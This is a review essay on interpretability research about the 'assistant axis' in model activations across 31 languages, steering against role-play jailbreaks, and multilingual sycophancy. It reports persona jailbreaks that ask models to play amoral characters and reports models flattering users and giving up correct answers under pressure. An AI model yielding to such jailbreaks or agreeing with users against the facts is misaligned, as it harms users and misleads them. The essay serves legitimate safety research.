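An untuned model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character, and tuning makes it answer as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this assistant character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role. An automatic judge checked whether the model had adopted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role.

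The largest difference among these averages separated fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, from professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The model's ordinary assistant character lay close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis as

*a* = μ_assistant − μ_roles,

where μ_assistant is the average activation when the model answers as itself and μ_roles is the average over the roles that it fully adopted.

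Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end made the model lose its usual identity. When asked to act as an economist and explain where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the push, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma speak in a mystical, theatrical style.

Jailbreaks that asked the models to play a harmful character had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Pushing the models towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers. They mostly redirected the conversation towards a harmless answer and refused only slightly more often. A single direction therefore affects both whether a model acts as an assistant and whether it avoids harm, which suggests that models don't store helpfulness and restraint entirely separately.

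Part of the assistant character also seems to exist before tuning. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to untuned versions of Gemma and Llama, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Such people appear in pretraining text in many languages.

However, the axis does not measure helping alone. A model playing an economist can still answer a question about inflation, and a model can refuse while fully in its assistant character. Lu and colleagues developed the axis in English.

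### The assistant character in 31 languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure in 31 languages. It used Qwen3-32B, 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, with translations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each tier's axes and the English axis, and how often the model fully adopted the role it was given. The tiers use Aziz and colleagues' cut-offs.

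| Tier | Similarity to the English axis | Roles fully adopted |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.85 | 82% |
| Medium-resource | 0.78 | 68% |
| Low-resource | 0.58 | 38% |

Figures for individual languages ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Random error explains little of this range. Two separate runs agreed at 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, and a standard correction for that much noise raises Swahili's 0.38 only to about 0.41.

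The axis was also shorter in languages with less web text, so the model's assistant character differed less from the roles it played. The model often failed to adopt roles in low-resource languages, which left fewer successful answers to average. To check whether this had caused the patterns, Yoo and colleagues recalculated the axes from all the answers, and the results barely changed. How finely the model's tokeniser splits a language predicted similarity to English almost as strongly as web share did. No human speakers checked the translations, so poor Swahili prompts may also have contributed.

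The assistant axis is less similar across languages when web text is scarcer, and refusal rates fall in much the same way. If the axis is a reasonable proxy for helping, these results are evidence against the two-representations account, which predicts that the helping direction hardly changes between languages.

Steering along different directions can still have similar effects, though. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, along with a jailbreak that asked it to play an amoral character. The model gave clear, useful help with 51% of the requests. Steering towards the assistant end reduced this to 23%, and strong steering worked about as well along the English axis as along each language's own axis. Steering away from the assistant end produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers along the language's own axis than along the English one. These averages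 could hide a larger difference in Swahili, but they suggest that much of the axis's effect is shared across languages.

The axes were also similar in content. Yoo and colleagues estimated which words each axis made the model more likely to produce. In 30 of the 31 languages, the top word was a plural noun for something offered or prescribed, usually "recommendations" or "policies".

Chinese was the exception. Its axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English axis, the lowest of any high-resource language. This is hard to explain by resources alone, because Qwen comes from a Chinese company and was probably trained on a lot of Chinese text. The Chinese axis was also the longest of all 31. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant character may put more emphasis on following rules, perhaps because of how Qwen models handle politically sensitive topics. Before steering, the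 model gave no clearly harmful answers to the jailbreak in Chinese, so a character that differs from the English one is not necessarily less safe.

Yoo and colleagues also report that the ordinary assistant character lies further from the assistant end of the English axis in low-resource languages, and that a smaller shift might therefore push the model out of that character. Their main measure does not support this well because it places each language's average activation on the English axis without subtracting the effect of the language itself. A Swahili text might score differently simply because it is in Swahili.

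A second measure avoids this problem by comparing ordinary answers with harmful, role-played ones in the same language. The distance between them was 0.080 times the typical activation size in high-resource languages and 0.057 times in low-resource ones. This agrees with their suggestion, but it is based on only two or three languages per tier, and the confidence intervals overlap.

Most of the detailed results come from one model. The similarity of the axes also rose with web share in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, though much less strongly in Llama.

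Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models represent helping along the same direction in different languages. Such a test would compare a model's activations on requests it attempts with those on acceptable requests it ignores or answers off topic, then check whether the difference points the same way in English and Yoruba. Until someone does this, the claim that models store helping in a language-neutral form rests on indirect evidence about how they represent meaning and the assistant character.

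The evidence about parameters also challenges the account's claim about refusing. If refusing were a habit tied to English, it should depend on parameters that matter mainly in English. But Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, found that models store safety-related information in parameters that different languages share.

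### Personality, emotion and bad character

Other traits also carry over between languages. *Personality Vector* (2025) describes changes to a model's parameters that adjust personality traits such as extraversion. Changes learned from English dialogue shifted the personality of a Korean model and a Chinese model in the intended direction.

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for the task of identifying the emotion in a text. The directions from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian were nearly parallel, with similarities between 0.94 and 0.96 in Qwen3-8B. The Chinese assistant axis in Qwen3-32B was much less like the English one. Models may therefore represent a well-defined task more similarly across languages than they represent a particular character, though the two studies used different models and methods.

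Harmful character traits may transfer better from high-resource languages to low-resource ones than the other way round. According to Yoo and colleagues, Kim and Kang found this pattern with directions for an "evil" persona. Refusal training showed a similar asymmetry between English and Latvian. If both good and bad traits transfer most easily from English, the asymmetry probably depends more on the model's proficiency in each language than on the trait.

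### Resisting flattery

The default account predicts that conditional behaviours other than refusal, such as disagreeing with a user who is wrong, also weaken in low-resource languages, even when no harm is involved. Models often agree with users regardless of the facts, which researchers call sycophancy. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured sycophancy in six models and 38 languages, using opinions on 33 topics ranging from entertainment to illegal activities.

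They did not ask the models to write anything. For each opinion, they wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated how probable each reply was under the model. A reply's score is

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ log P(token *i* | the prompt and the earlier tokens),

where *N* is the number of tokens. Dividing by *N* stops longer replies from losing simply because they are longer. The table gives the share of cases in which the agreeing reply scored higher.

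| Model | High-resource | Low-resource (such as Hindi, Tamil and Urdu) | Nearly absent from tuning data (such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models preferred agreement more often in the languages nearly absent from tuning data. The increase was almost as large on neutral topics as on safety-critical ones (18.2 and 19.8 points in Qwen, for example). Poor recognition of harm cannot explain the result on neutral topics, so something more general must weaken too.

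However, much of the increase could come from models losing the ability to tell the replies apart, rather than becoming more agreeable. A model choosing at random would pick the agreeing reply half the time, and most of the rates in the last column are between 35% and 57%. Random choice does not explain why several models agreed more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, but a model can also assign a higher probability to one translated reply because its wording is more familiar.

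Some of the disagreeing replies were refusals, so the test also partly measures refusal. This matters least on neutral topics, which is another reason to give those results more weight.

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M kept their preference for disagreement in languages such as Hindi and Tamil, which their developers had targeted. Shah and colleagues attribute this to tokenisers that handle Indian scripts efficiently and call it causal evidence, but the models also had more training data in these languages, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. The results do show that resistance to flattery can persist outside the best-resourced languages, as the coverage account predicts.

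### Giving way and not knowing

A model may also agree with a false claim because it doesn't know the answer. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, distinguished this from giving in to pressure. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages and then challenged each answer, for instance by claiming that most people disagreed with it. The table shows how often the models abandoned correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

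| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |

Qwen gave way to pressure most in English, where it was most accurate, and least in Japanese, where it was least accurate. On a second set of questions, it again gave way most in English and least in Japanese. One would expect the opposite if resistance to pressure were a fragile habit that worked best in English. Perhaps giving way is partly a form of helpfulness. Some of the challenges asked the model to reconsider, and a model that follows instructions most readily in English might also comply with these requests most readily in English.

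All six languages are high-resource, so the study has no data on languages such as Yoruba or Khmer. But its results suggest why agreement might rise there. Across the six, Qwen changed 36% of its correct TruthfulQA answers under pressure and 74% of its incorrect ones. If these rates held in every language, a model that knew 70% of the answers in one language would change about 47% of its answers there (0.7 × 36% + 0.3 × 74%). In a language where it knew only 25%, it would change about 65%. It would seem much more sycophantic in the second language, although its tendency to give way had not changed. Changing a wrong answer when challenged is also often sensible.

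Pokharel and Agrawal found that asking models to reason step by step, or to work through the question in English first, reduced sycophancy more than telling them to stand by their answers. This also suggests that sycophancy comes partly from difficulty accessing knowledge.

The evidence on flattery therefore gives limited support for dividing behaviours into default and conditional ones. The increase in flattery on neutral topics shows that behaviours other than refusing harmful requests also weaken in low-resource languages, as both the default account and the coverage account predict. But a loss of understanding could produce much of this increase, and Qwen's results in English show that a conditional behaviour can be weakest in the language a model handles best. Neither study of flattery measured whether models admit ignorance. That would test the default account better, because a model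 should have more reason to admit ignorance in a language it handles poorly.
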